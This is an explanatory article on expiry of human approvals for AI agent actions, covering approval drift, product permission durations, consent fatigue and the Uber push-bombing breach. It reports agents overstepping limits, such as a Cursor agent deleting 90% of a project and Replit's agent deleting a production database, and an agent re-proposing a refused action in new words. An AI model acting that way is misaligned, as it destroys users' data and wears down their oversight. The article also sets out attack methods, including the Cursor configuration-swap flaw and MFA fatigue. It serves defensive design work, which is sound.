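# How long a human approval of an AI agent's action should stay valid

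## What is a time-limited approval, and why is its length disputed?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, change files, send messages or make payments. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agent systems pause before them and ask a person for permission. A time-limited approval is permission that expires after a set period. Builders and researchers disagree about how long that period should be. With a long period, the facts behind the person's answer may change before the agent acts, but with a short one the agent has to ask more often, and people who get the same kind of question all day tend to stop reading it.

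### From 10:00 to 14:00

Suppose a company has an agent that looks after its servers. At 10:00 the agent finds the backup disk nearly full and proposes to delete the old database backups at 14:00, when the servers are quiet. The agent's model only produces text. A surrounding program, called a harness, reads that text and carries out the actions in it. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of the design decisions behind such programs, Joshi (2026) treats a model's reply as "a request, not a decision". Here the harness holds the command back and sends the database's owner an approval request, which is a message asking a person to allow or refuse an action the agent proposes. This one contains the command, a list of the existing backups and two buttons.

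The owner opens the approval request at 10:20. A backup runs every day at noon, so the owner expects the old copies to be unnecessary by 14:00 and presses "allow". At 12:10 the noon backup fails, and the failure goes into a log that the harness does not read. At 14:00 the agent finds the approval on record, runs the command and deletes the only good copies of the database.

Nobody tampered with anything, and the command that ran was exactly the one the owner had read. But the owner had said yes on the condition that the noon backup succeeded, and the approval didn't include that condition. The backup's failure at 12:10 is an example of drift, which means any change after approval that would have altered the person's answer. Most changes are not drift. If a colleague had renamed an unrelated folder at 11:00, the owner would still have said yes. Drift is therefore hard for software to detect,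 because a program can record that a backup failed, but whether the failure matters depends on what the owner had in mind. Drift can also occur when the request itself stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example in which a person approves payment of an invoice and the vendor's status then changes to blocked. The invoice hasn't changed, but the old approval should no longer release the money.

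Drift can happen during what security engineers have long called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval between checking that an action is acceptable and carrying it out. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which often read the state of something in one step and act on it in a later step as if nothing had changed. Its main concern is an attacker who makes a change during the gap. The backup case has no attacker, and Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) argue in *Approved Too Late* that none is necessary, because ordinary events can make a correct approval wrong. The approver they study is a model that guards an automated control system, but they extend the point to any approver whose answer takes time to arrive.

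They also measure an approval's age from when the system observed the facts, not from the verdict. The list of backups on the owner's screen dated from 10:00, so by this measure the approval was already twenty minutes old when the owner gave it, and four hours old by the time of the deletion.

Gaps of this length have several ordinary causes. Here the agent had scheduled the work for a quiet hour, while in other systems the agent is busy with other tasks. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves the whole proposed action as a snapshot, lets the agent work on other tasks while it waits for an answer, and resumes the action from the saved point once the answer arrives. The snapshot also fixes the details of the command, which protects the owner against an agent that alters the command after approval, but not against a failed backup.

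Agents also make it easier for approval and action to become separated. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of merging a code change into a project. Before agents, the person who approved the merge typically also held the login session that authorized it, so approving and merging were almost a single act. Now the agent may hold the credential while the person reviews the change somewhere else. Unless the system checks for the approval at the moment of the merge, the merge can go through with an outdated approval or none at all.

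### Three clocks

"Expiry" can refer to any of three clocks, and shortening one of them leaves the other two as they were.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | In the backup example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request timeout | the agent sends the approval request | someone answers, or the time runs out | runs from 10:00 to 10:20 |
| Validity window of a one-time approval | the person says yes | the agent acts, or the time runs out | starts at 10:20 and has to last 3 hours 40 minutes for the deletion to go ahead |
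| Duration of a standing approval | the person allows a kind of action | the session or period ends, or someone withdraws the approval | never starts, because the owner allowed one deletion only |

The request timeout limits how long a request can wait for an answer. According to Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*, an ordinary request for extra access expires after 24 hours without an answer, and the requester must file a new one. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for people who build agents, waits seven days. The guide also describes waits of minutes for some kinds of request and of months or years for others.

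A one-time approval covers a single action and can't be reused. Its validity window is the time after the approval during which the agent may still act. Overslash, a small vendor of permission software for agents, gives an approved action 15 minutes. With that setting, the owner's approval would have expired at 10:35, and the agent would have had to ask again at 14:00, when anyone could see that the backup had failed.

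A standing approval covers repeated actions of the same kind. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, which documents a coding agent, lists the usual options: allow this call once, allow the tool for the rest of the chat, always allow it on this machine, or reject. An "always" approval does not expire, and one for the rest of the chat lasts until the chat ends. Standing approvals also differ in scope. They may cover one exact command, every command that begins the same way, or everything a tool can do. Joshi points out that with broader approvals, the agent asks fewer questions but the person has to trust it more. Permission to repeat one harmless command for a year can be less risky than permission to run anything for an hour.

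Keeper's *Configuring the Approval Duration*, the manual for a product that controls employees' access to protected files and programs, describes all three clocks. It deals with human users, but the same structure applies to AI agents. By default, a pending request stays open for 72 hours, an approved request stays usable for 24 hours, and file access, once open, lasts 4 hours. The first two periods add up. Someone can file a request on Monday at 10:00, get approval just before 10:00 on Thursday and use it just before 10:00 on Friday. By then the facts in the request are almost four days old, even though every timer has worked as configured. An administrator who shortens only the 24-hour setting can remove at most a quarter of that delay. New settings also apply only to new requests, so approvals already given keep their old length.

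### When the time runs out

Expiry only ends the approval. The system still needs a rule for what to do next, and three such rules are common.

It can refuse, in which case the agent does not act and someone has to start over if the action is still necessary. This keeps the backups safe, but the disk continues to fill up.

It can ask again, which is re-approval. The owner gets a second message at 14:00 and decides with whatever is known at 14:00.

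Or the system can rerun the policy check and involve the person only if it fails. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, takes this approach in its draft work on approvals, which treats a person's approval as "one input to a fresh decision". *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer's agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a payout of $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The paper's design separates the approval, which is a record that someone decided, from the allowance, which is permission to proceed now. The new estimate cancels the allowance, so the system holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. The approval stays in the log as an accurate record of the earlier decision. Saha (2026),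 a draft internet specification for agent permissions, also provides for approvals that expire and are re-evaluated.

A repeated policy check requires nothing from the person when it passes, but it can only catch violations of rules that somebody wrote into the policy. The insurer's policy included a threshold. The company with the backups would have needed a rule such as "keep at least two sound copies" for the check at 14:00 to stop the deletion. Otherwise, the check would have passed and the agent would have deleted the backups.

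Often nobody is there to answer an approval request. The owner may be at lunch, or the agent may be running on an overnight schedule. The outcome then depends on how the system handles an unanswered request. Joshi sets out the choices. Refusing the request after a timeout keeps work moving, but in effect the software has answered for the person. Waiting without limit leaves the decision to the person but stalls the task. Sending a single reminder after a delay notifies the person again, but the task is still stalled. Joshi's own rule is that the harness must never answer a request automatically while it is running. The cloud services above let requests lapse, and Cloudflare's guide suggests that after a timeout the developer's code either rejects the action or escalates it to a manager.

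Waiting for approval makes little sense when nobody is watching a run, and Joshi's rule in that case is to refuse immediately any action that would need a person. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the manual page for an agent that runs commands on its user's computer, describes a setting for when a command needs approval but no screen is reachable to show the request. The agent blocks the command by default, but the user can choose a looser setting, such as one that allows commands on an allowlist. No careful default treats silence as approval, because someone who hasn't read a request hasn't agreed to it.

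The message returned to the agent should also distinguish a lapsed request from a refusal. Both mean "do not act", but the agent should drop the plan if the owner said no, while it may reasonably ask again later if nobody answered. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" can lead the model to retry or look for a way around the block, so the message should name who or what refused and state that the action did not happen.

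### Renew often, or ask seldom

The argument for short periods is that an approval becomes less reliable over time. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this authorization decay in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of how agents receive and use authority. They describe how authority that was once valid "becomes stale, excessive, or ambiguous" as the work goes on. The backup approval went stale. A permission can also outlast its task, or the user can change the instructions halfway and leave it unclear what the approval still covers. The problem gets worse the longer and more independently the agent works. According to the review, a call that was fine as the first step of a task may not be fine as the fiftieth. On this view, asking again is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent, especially before an irreversible action. Only the owner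 knew that the noon backup mattered, and asking again at 14:00 would have let the owner use that knowledge.

Those who favor longer approvals argue that every request takes attention, and that the main harm is less careful review of some later request. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe a programmer who asks a coding agent to rework a login module and then faces dozens of approval requests, one for each file write or command. They write that people in that position become "OK-button machines". The OpenID Foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) has a section on the same problem, which it calls consent fatigue, and Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) warns that oversight becomes meaningless when users approve by reflex. Shorter periods quickly increase the number of requests: an eight-hour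 day of continuous work requires two with a standing approval of four hours, but 32 with one of 15 minutes.

This problem arose in login security before it arose with AI agents. Many companies use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. In one common form, the user's phone shows a message and the user taps to approve or refuse the login. A user who approves a login they didn't start lets a stranger into the account. The attacker who broke into Uber in 2022 got such an approval by sending repeated requests.

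The backup example also supports this side. The noon backup works nearly every day, so the owner gives the same yes to a second question at 14:00 as to the first. After some months of this, the owner may well press "allow" on the one day the backup fails. Researchers have measured how quickly people become less careful with repetition, and nobody in the dispute seriously denies that it happens.

Surapani and colleagues accept both that "excessive reauthorization breeds fatigue" and that "insufficient reauthorization permits stale authority". They add that tired users choose broad grants of the "remember my approval" kind. Wang and colleagues similarly object that "always allow" widens what the agent may do without the user noticing. A very short approval period, such as 15 minutes, can therefore lead an annoyed user to grant a permission with no time limit.

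The disagreement is mostly about how often the facts change in a way that matters, how much damage a stale action does, and how much attention each extra question takes. It also depends on what the extra question contains. If the message at 14:00 repeats the text from 10:00, the owner learns nothing and has one more reason to stop reading. A first line such as "the noon backup failed" would give the owner a reason to refuse.

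## What goes wrong when an approval lasts too long?

A coding agent usually waits for a person's "yes" and acts on it within moments, so a one-time approval has little time to go stale. Most long-lasting approvals are standing approvals, and many of these have no end date. Others age in background systems, where an action can wait days for an answer.

### How long approvals last in current products

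Wang and colleagues examined 21 widely used agent systems, working from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports up to April 2026. Fifteen of the systems pause the agent during a run to ask a person. The simplest prompts offer only "allow" and "deny". In the most common design, the person can also tell the system to remember the answer for the rest of the session or permanently.

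In most of the products in the survey, an agent's permissions only grow, because each "always allow" adds a permission that nothing later removes. Wang and colleagues found two systems that support any narrowing, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator policy. They found none that gives the user an overview of how far the agent's permissions have widened during a session.

In April, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still asked the user before most risky actions. According to Anthropic's current manual, new interactive sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Users who want to answer the prompts themselves have to choose manual mode.

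Product manuals give more exact durations than the survey does. The table below uses the manuals for Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and IBM's development assistant Bob, as well as *Approvals*, the reference page for the approval commands of the agent OpenClaw.

| Product | What the user chooses | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | "Don't ask again" for a shell command | Permanently, in that code repository |
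| Claude Code | Allow file edits | Until the session ends |
| Codex | Add a command to the allow list | Across future runs, through the user's own rules file |
| Bob | Approve | One call |
| Bob | Approve for task | That task |
| OpenClaw | Always allow a command | No expiry given; covers the exact command in one folder |
| OpenClaw | Always allow a command in a scheduled job | Until someone revokes it, unless the user sets a number of days |

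OpenClaw's grant for scheduled jobs can carry an expiry date, such as 30 days, but by default it has none. The shell-command approval in Claude Code goes into a settings file and applies to every later session in the repository. (Wang and colleagues list Claude Code's "always allow" among the per-session permissions, which is true of file edits but not of shell commands.)

Permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a shell command is permanent, even though a shell command can do everything a file edit can and more. The shell permission probably lasts longer because its scope is narrower. A saved shell rule covers one command or one family of commands, so it looks safer to keep.

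Long waits are more common when an agent works in the background. Cloudflare's guide describes waits of months or years for stored workflows. When a program written by the agent pauses before a tool call, the developer sets the expiry. By the time someone answers, the facts behind the request may not have been updated since it was made.

In the guide's sample code for an expense workflow, the program checks the expense, waits up to seven days for approval, and then processes the expense without repeating the check. This is harmless in the sample, which only checks that the amount is above zero. But if a developer put a budget check in the same place, the program could spend against a balance that was up to a week old.

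Another sample handles sensitive actions that need several approvers. It records the time of each approval but checks only that there are enough of them. If one manager approves on Monday and the other on Friday, the action goes ahead on Friday, even if Monday's approver has since learned something that would change their decision.

A similar problem can arise when an agent's program resumes after a pause. Cloudflare's system replays the results of completed calls from a log, then carries out the approved call. This keeps the program from repeating actions it has already taken, but the program also continues with whatever it read before the pause.

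Some designs are much stricter. In teaching slides from UT Austin, an approval expires after 15 minutes, the same period that Overslash uses. The system in the slides also rejects an approval if the action has changed since the person saw it.

### Four kinds of drift

An approval can go out of date because of a change in the world, in what was approved, in the agent's task, or in the approver's wishes or authority. A shorter time limit helps with some of these changes much more than with others.

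**Conditions change after an approval**, as they did when the noon backup failed. Prices, stock levels and account balances also change without anyone telling the agent. A shorter validity window helps because it leaves less time for such changes.

The owner might also have attached a condition to the approval, such as "only if the noon backup worked". Current prompts aren't designed to handle conditions. Claude Code lets a user add a comment when approving an action, but according to Anthropic's manual, the program runs the action before passing the comment to the model. The model would have received the owner's condition after the backups were gone. The options that create a standing approval don't accept comments.

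**The approved thing changes.** People often approve something by its name, and the name can stay the same while the contents change. In the manual's example prompt, Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project, and offers to stop asking about commands that begin that way. The command runs whatever script the project currently lists under "test". If someone rewrites that script six months later, the saved approval covers the new version too, because the command's text still matches.

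Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a serious flaw of this sort in 2025. The editor can start extra tools for its agent, using commands stored in a configuration file in the project folder. Cursor asked the user whether to trust each new tool in a project, but up to version 1.2.4, it did not ask again if the tool's command changed.

Teams often share such files through a repository. A person with permission to change the files could add a harmless tool, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a harmful command. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's computer without any warning. The security firm Check Point disclosed the flaw (CVE-2025-54136). Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, which asks for approval again whenever the tool's entry in the file changes.

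A time limit would have been a poor fix. With a 15-minute limit, an attacker could still have changed the command five minutes after approval, while other users would have had to keep approving tools that had not changed. Cursor instead requires a new approval only when the entry changes, which catches a substitution however quickly it comes. But if the entry starts a program stored elsewhere, someone could replace that program without changing the entry, and the comparison would miss it.

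Other products use similar checks. In OpenClaw, editing a scheduled job cancels the job's standing approvals. An "always allow" for an ordinary command covers only the exact arguments and folder that the user approved. OpenClaw added the folder restriction in August 2026, and users who upgrade have to approve affected commands again. Claude Code's auto mode trusts the code upload destinations that the user had configured when the session started, but if a destination's address changes during the session, it treats the new address as untrusted.

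**The agent's task changes.** *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a sensible reason to allow deletions for the cleanup, but the setting wasn't limited to that task.

A time limit helps here only if it expires near the end of the task. Bob's "approve for task" option fits better because the permission ends when the task does. But the user still has to start a new task when the work changes. Someone who finishes a cleanup and then types "now restructure the project" into the same conversation may carry the old permission over without noticing.

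In a long session, an agent can also keep a permission but lose the limits the user placed on it. The permission is in a settings file or in the harness, while the limits are often just sentences in the conversation, such as "delete only files you created". When a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness condenses the older part and can lose these instructions. Zhong and colleagues found lost instructions among the causes in 28 of the 290 reports they studied.

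Some accidents with broad permissions don't involve drift. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues cite the deletion as an example of permissions that widen over time, but they also trace it to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. If so, the permission was too broad from the start, and an earlier expiry would not necessarily have prevented the deletion.

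**The approver's wishes or authority change.** People change their minds, move to other jobs or lose the right to approve things. The system then has to detect the change and apply it to work already under way, and some products have been slow to do this. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, if an administrator forbade auto mode, a session already running in that mode stayed in it until the session ended. Anthropic now says a running session leaves auto mode when it receives the new setting.

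Users had a similar delay with their own rules. Before version 2.1.234, a user who opened the permissions list while the agent was working had to wait for the agent to finish its turn. Changes to the list now apply from the agent's next tool call. In OpenClaw, a revoked grant stops working the next time the scheduled job starts.

The authority behind an approval can also lapse without anyone revoking it. Teams can store Claude Code's permission settings alongside a project's code, so that every developer gets the same rules. A rule written by someone who has since left the company still applies to everyone else. An expiry date makes someone who is still responsible review the rule, which is useful even if nothing else has changed.

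### Measuring the gap

Two research teams have tested what happens when something changes between an agent's check and its action. Neither experiment included a human approver, so both measured the shorter gap that exists even when the agent doesn't need approval.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that look at a web page, take several seconds to plan their next step, and then click. It tests them in nine cases built with pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites. In one test, the agent is told to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The price is $500 when the agent reads the page but rises to $700 before the agent clicks "buy". On other pages, an advertisement moves into the spot where the agent is about to click, or a one-time login code expires.

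Seven of the ten open-source agents in the study failed all 14 tests. The other three handled moving buttons because they identify a button by the page's underlying code rather than its position on the screen. They still failed all nine tests with changing data or expiring codes, since finding the right "buy" button doesn't help when the price beside it has changed.

These results are strong evidence that the agents do not check the page again before they act. They are weaker evidence of how often this causes problems in ordinary use, because the researchers used their own pages and timed the changes to fall between an agent's last look and its action.

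Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents that had failed every test. A monitor records changes to the page's text, structure and layout while the agent is planning. If the record shows a change just before the click, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. With this check, the agent passed every test in all ten runs. A written instruction to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference.

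The check cut the time between the agent's last look at the page and its click from roughly 10 seconds, spent planning, to about 0.13 seconds, and it added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It ignores purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background color, but it can't separate important changes from other harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that a routine advertisement refresh can still stop the agent and trigger an alert. On a busy page, the check could therefore add interruptions.

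*Mind the Gap* studies the time between two tool calls, such as looking up a free calendar slot and then booking it. Its experiment uses 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office accounts. The researchers read through the correct sequence of steps for each task and judged 56 tasks vulnerable, meaning that a later step relied on something that could have changed since an earlier one.

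They tried three defenses:

- Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor, which looked for risky pairs of tools, detected 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's actual plans. It worked from descriptions of the tools and had no information about what the user wanted.
- Combining two tools into a single operation did much more to shorten the gap. With all the defenses in use, the average time between the two calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

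The paper also reports that the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The starting figure is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. But it matches what the monitor would have detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. The percentages therefore probably count only the cases that the monitor detected, and the real share was much higher both before and after.

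Human approval makes the gap between check and action far longer than in either experiment. The backup owner's approval had to last 3 hours and 40 minutes, about 1,300 times the 10 seconds that a web agent spends planning. A seven-day wait is about 60,000 times as long. The danger doesn't grow in proportion, because ticket prices change much more often than backups fail. Combining the check and the action worked best against the gap in *Mind the Gap*, but that isn't possible when a person has to approve at 10:20 an action due at 14:00. The system can only check again before it acts, as the web-page monitor does, or ask the person again.

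### How frequent requests lead to permanent approvals

Asking again can also make approvals last longer, because a user who is tired of questions can usually turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

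Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because an interpreter will run any program it receives. It is unclear from the announcement whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule has in effect allowed everything. If they refer only to users with a rule, about half of those users have, which is still nearly a quarter of all active users.

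OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a manual page for Codex, warns against this kind of rule because broad permissions "often erase the very boundary" that the review is supposed to protect. It recommends narrow permissions instead, such as permission to run a project's tests.

A broad rule can also take effect again after the user has stopped relying on it. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code, since they would let commands skip the reviewing model. The rules stay in the settings file, and according to Anthropic, they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to manual mode to check the agent's work more closely may see few approval prompts because of a rule from months earlier.

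Approval prompts can make a broad permission the easiest choice. Zhong and colleagues show a Codex session in which the user asked the agent to replace one word in one file. Codex generated a shell script of several commands and asked for approval to run it. One option was to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option to avoid a second prompt about the one-word change would also stop being asked about other edits made with that command.

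Such permissions also appear in reports of accidents. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports about agents and files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 products. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without a demonstrated effect. Most are software problems that users reported on GitHub. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then used an agent to label the full set and reviewed its work.

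A report could have more than one cause. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user did get a prompt, but it gave too little information for a sensible decision. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script. Among the incidents and attacks where the researchers could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse.

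Zhong and colleagues conclude from these reports that too many uninformative prompts "drive users to always allow". This is plausible, but the reports alone can't establish it. They don't always include the user's reason for turning the prompts off, and some users may have wanted an agent that works unattended from the start. People are also much more likely to write about an agent that destroys their files than one that doesn't, so 80 out of 290 is not the accident rate for automatic approval.

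Anthropic's figures cover ordinary users, including the many who had no accident, but they show what people chose, not why. Anthropic also published them to support its decision to replace most prompts with a model, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. The announcement does give a motive in one case, that of the payroll company Gusto, which adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. In a separate Anthropic test with 1,053 people, reviewers missed more of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

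Vendors can make permanent approvals harder to create. For example, Claude Code leaves out the "don't ask again" option when the prompt can't show everything the rule would allow. But the user can still write the rule by hand or turn off the checks for the whole session. Removing the option without reducing the number of prompts may lead people to grant broader permissions.

A short time limit can therefore make approvals last longer on average. Suppose that 1,000 users each have a standing approval of 24 hours, and the vendor shortens it to 15 minutes. If 997 of them accept the new limit and three become annoyed and create a rule that stays in place for a year, the average approval now lasts about 26.5 hours:

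(997 × 0.25 hours + 3 × 8,760 hours) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 26.5 hours

The average does not measure harm, since a permanent rule for one harmless command may never cause any. But in Anthropic's data, far more than three in a thousand people have permanent or unlimited permissions, and many of their rules cover almost anything the agent might do.

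## What did the Uber breach show about repeated approval requests?

In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber by using a stolen password to trigger login requests until the account's owner accepted one. Users of coding agents can turn off repeated prompts, but a person receiving these login requests may have no such setting, and accepting one can look like the only way to stop them. The breach is a well-known case of someone giving in to repeated requests, but it is limited as evidence about short validity windows because the requests had nothing to do with them.

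### One acceptance after several refusals

According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), an attacker got hold of an outside contractor's password, probably by buying it on the dark web after malware had infected the contractor's own device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login. The contractor did not approve the first requests, which kept the attacker out, but eventually accepted one. Uber doesn't give the number of requests or the time between them.

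From there the attacker reached other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in several tools, including the messaging service Slack. InfoQ's *Multi-Factor Authentication Fatigue Key Factor in Uber Breach* reports that the attacker also found a script on the internal network containing administrator credentials for the system that managed Uber's login secrets. The attacker downloaded internal messages and got into a tool for managing invoices, but Uber found no sign that the attacker had changed its code or accessed customer data held by its cloud providers.

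Uber's statement doesn't mention any message to the contractor. According to InfoQ, a security researcher contacted the hacker, who described messaging the contractor on WhatsApp, claiming to be from Uber's IT department, and saying that the notifications would stop only if the contractor accepted one. Dark Reading's *Uber* places this message after the refusals.

This detail seems to rest on the attacker's word, and the attacker's story didn't always match Uber's. The security consultancy HALOCK recounts an earlier version in which the attacker persuaded an employee to reveal a password. But the tactic is credible. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, covers the hacking group that Uber blamed and similar groups. It found a few cases in which attackers posed as help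 desk staff in chat messages and urged employees to approve login requests.

If the attacker did send the message, fatigue only partly explains the approval. The message gave the contractor a reason for the annoying requests and a way to stop them. The repetition would have made that reason more believable, since a faulty login system could plausibly send many requests. The contractor would then have approved deliberately, based on false information. The early refusals also suggest that the contractor was paying attention, because someone approving by reflex would probably have accepted the first request.

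In this kind of attack, which security agencies call push bombing or an MFA (multi-factor authentication) fatigue attack, the attacker sends a person login approval requests until one is accepted. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes attackers who trigger hundreds of requests in a short time. The term "fatigue" covers several different reasons for approving a request. A user may press "accept" by accident, to make the requests stop, or because they believe one is genuine. The Cyber Safety Review Board adds that some requests came late at night, and that some attackers paid employees to approve them.

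### The arithmetic of repetition

The attacker needs one acceptance, while the user has to refuse every time. Suppose the user accepts each request with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The chance of refusing all of *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one acceptance is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1%, ten requests give the attacker a 10% chance of getting in, and 100 requests give about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th request and reaches 95% at about the 300th.

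The 1% has a basis in data. Microsoft's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Users can approve a simple request without entering anything from the login screen. But this is the share of users who accept a first request, and the formula requires the chance that one particular user accepts each of a hundred. The formula also assumes that the user's answers are independent, which is unlikely.

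The table compares three assumptions. All of them fit Microsoft's figure for the first request.

| Assumption | Chance that a user accepts at least one of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Every request has a separate 1% chance | 63% |
| 1% of users accept the first request, and the others never accept any | 1% |
| The chance starts at 1% and doubles after every 25 requests | 98% |

The second row is an extreme case of people differing from one another. A user who has refused ten requests is probably more careful than average, and may have recognized the attack and reported it. In the third row, the user gets more tired or annoyed as the requests continue, and a message from a false IT department could raise the chance of approval much more suddenly. The first-request figure can't show which row is closest to the truth, so it can't show how well push bombing works. InfoQ repeats a boast, attributed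 to a Lapsus$ attacker, that an employee called 100 times at 1 a.m. will "more than likely" accept. That is close to the formula's 63%, but it is weak evidence.

The formula works better for an attacker who has the passwords of 100 employees and sends each of them one request. Different people's answers are much closer to independent, and 1% is the right figure for a first request, so 63% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that at least one of them accepts. Nobody receives a second request, so nobody accepts because repeated requests wore them down.

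### Does the case apply to agents?

At Uber, an attacker sent every request in the series, and the right response was to deny them all. None of the requests was to renew an expired approval. By contrast, when an agent has to renew its approvals often, most of its requests are for legitimate actions.

A 15-minute standing approval leads to 32 requests a day, for which the formula gives 28% when *p* is 1%. That would be the chance of a harmful approval only if all 32 requests were harmful. If only one is harmful, the relevant chance is that the person approves that one. It could be far higher than 1%, since the person has been approving the others all day, but the Uber case can't show how much higher. Experiments on habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition, are better evidence. The breach is also a single case that became public because the attack succeeded, with no comparison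 group of contractors who received fewer requests.

The Uber case applies more directly to an agent that asks again after a refusal, as Joshi warns a model may. If the backup owner refuses the deletion and the agent proposes it again in slightly different words, the owner could approve it by mistake each time. As at Uber, the person being asked has already rejected the action, but here the repeated requests don't require an attacker. A system therefore needs rules for how long refusals stay valid, as well as approvals.

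Those who favor longer approvals can reply that routine re-approval makes people more vulnerable to an attack. Someone who sees login requests only after typing a password has good reason to suspect one that arrives at any other time. But someone whose programs send a new request whenever a login expires in the background learns that requests appear without warning and are usually harmless, so a false one doesn't stand out.

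Microsoft's 1% figure gives this reply fairly weak support. Those users accepted the first request, before repeated requests could have worn them down, so something else must have led them to accept. Habit from genuine logins is a plausible cause, but so is an accidental tap. The figure also doesn't separate people who receive many genuine requests from people who receive few.

The reply is stronger for agents than for logins. A person who receives a login request can refuse it if they aren't logging in at that moment. An agent chooses when to send its requests, so nearly all of them arrive when the person hasn't just done anything to prompt them. So the backup owner can't spot a bad request by noticing that it was unexpected.

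The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that some companies responded to the Lapsus$ attacks by shortening login sessions, so that employees had to re-authenticate more often. A stolen session then stops working sooner, but employees also get more genuine requests, which makes a false one harder to notice. The Board suggests another approach for online services, which could replace the cookies that keep a user logged in, perhaps every hour, without asking the user anything. This also shortens the life of a stolen cookie. It suits logins because the service only has to confirm that the same user is still there. Approval of an agent's action also depends on whether the action is still a good idea, and replacing a credential doesn't test that.

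### Repairs for logins, and their use for agents

Okta (2022), which sells login systems, argues that telling users to refuse unexpected requests isn't enough, because the fault lies in systems that let the attack start. The main fixes therefore change the request or the system behind it.

The best known defense is number matching. The login screen shows a number, and the user has to type it into the phone app to approve. In push bombing, only the attacker sees the login screen, so a tired user can't approve just by tapping and would have to guess the number. Each attempt also produces a new number, so sending more requests helps the attacker little. Suppose a user gives in 1% of the time and then guesses a two-digit number. Each request has about a 0.01% chance of being approved, and the chance that at least one of 100 requests is approved is about 1%.

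Weinert reports that number matching and extra information in the request, used together, eliminated MFA fatigue attacks in Microsoft's studies of its own product on live customer systems. Microsoft later made number matching compulsory for push notifications in its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*. Weinert acknowledges that an attacker can still send the number to the user through another channel, such as WhatsApp, where someone reportedly wrote to Uber's contractor.

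Number matching helps less with agents than with logins. It shows that the approver can see the screen where a login began, but an agent's request is usually genuine, and the risk is that the person approves it without reading it. Someone can copy two digits without reading the command above them. A closer equivalent for agents would make the owner type the name of the database whose backups the agent wants to delete. Even typing the name could become a habit if the agent asked about the same database every day.

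Extra information in the request carries over better to agent approvals. Microsoft's version shows the location of the login attempt and the program the user would be opening. For an agent, the useful facts are what the action will affect and what has changed since the last approval. These facts have to come from a reliable source. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers used commercial services to make their connections appear to come from near their targets, which would make the location in a request look normal. An agent that writes its own explanation can similarly make a bad action look routine, so it is safer for the harness to supply the facts.

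A cap limits *n* in the formula. If a system stops after five requests and *p* is 1%, the attacker's chance is about 5%, compared with 63% after 100. A cap on all of an agent's requests would soon interfere with ordinary work, because once the agent reached it, the system would have to either block all further actions or allow them without asking. A cap on only repeats of a refused action would interfere much less.

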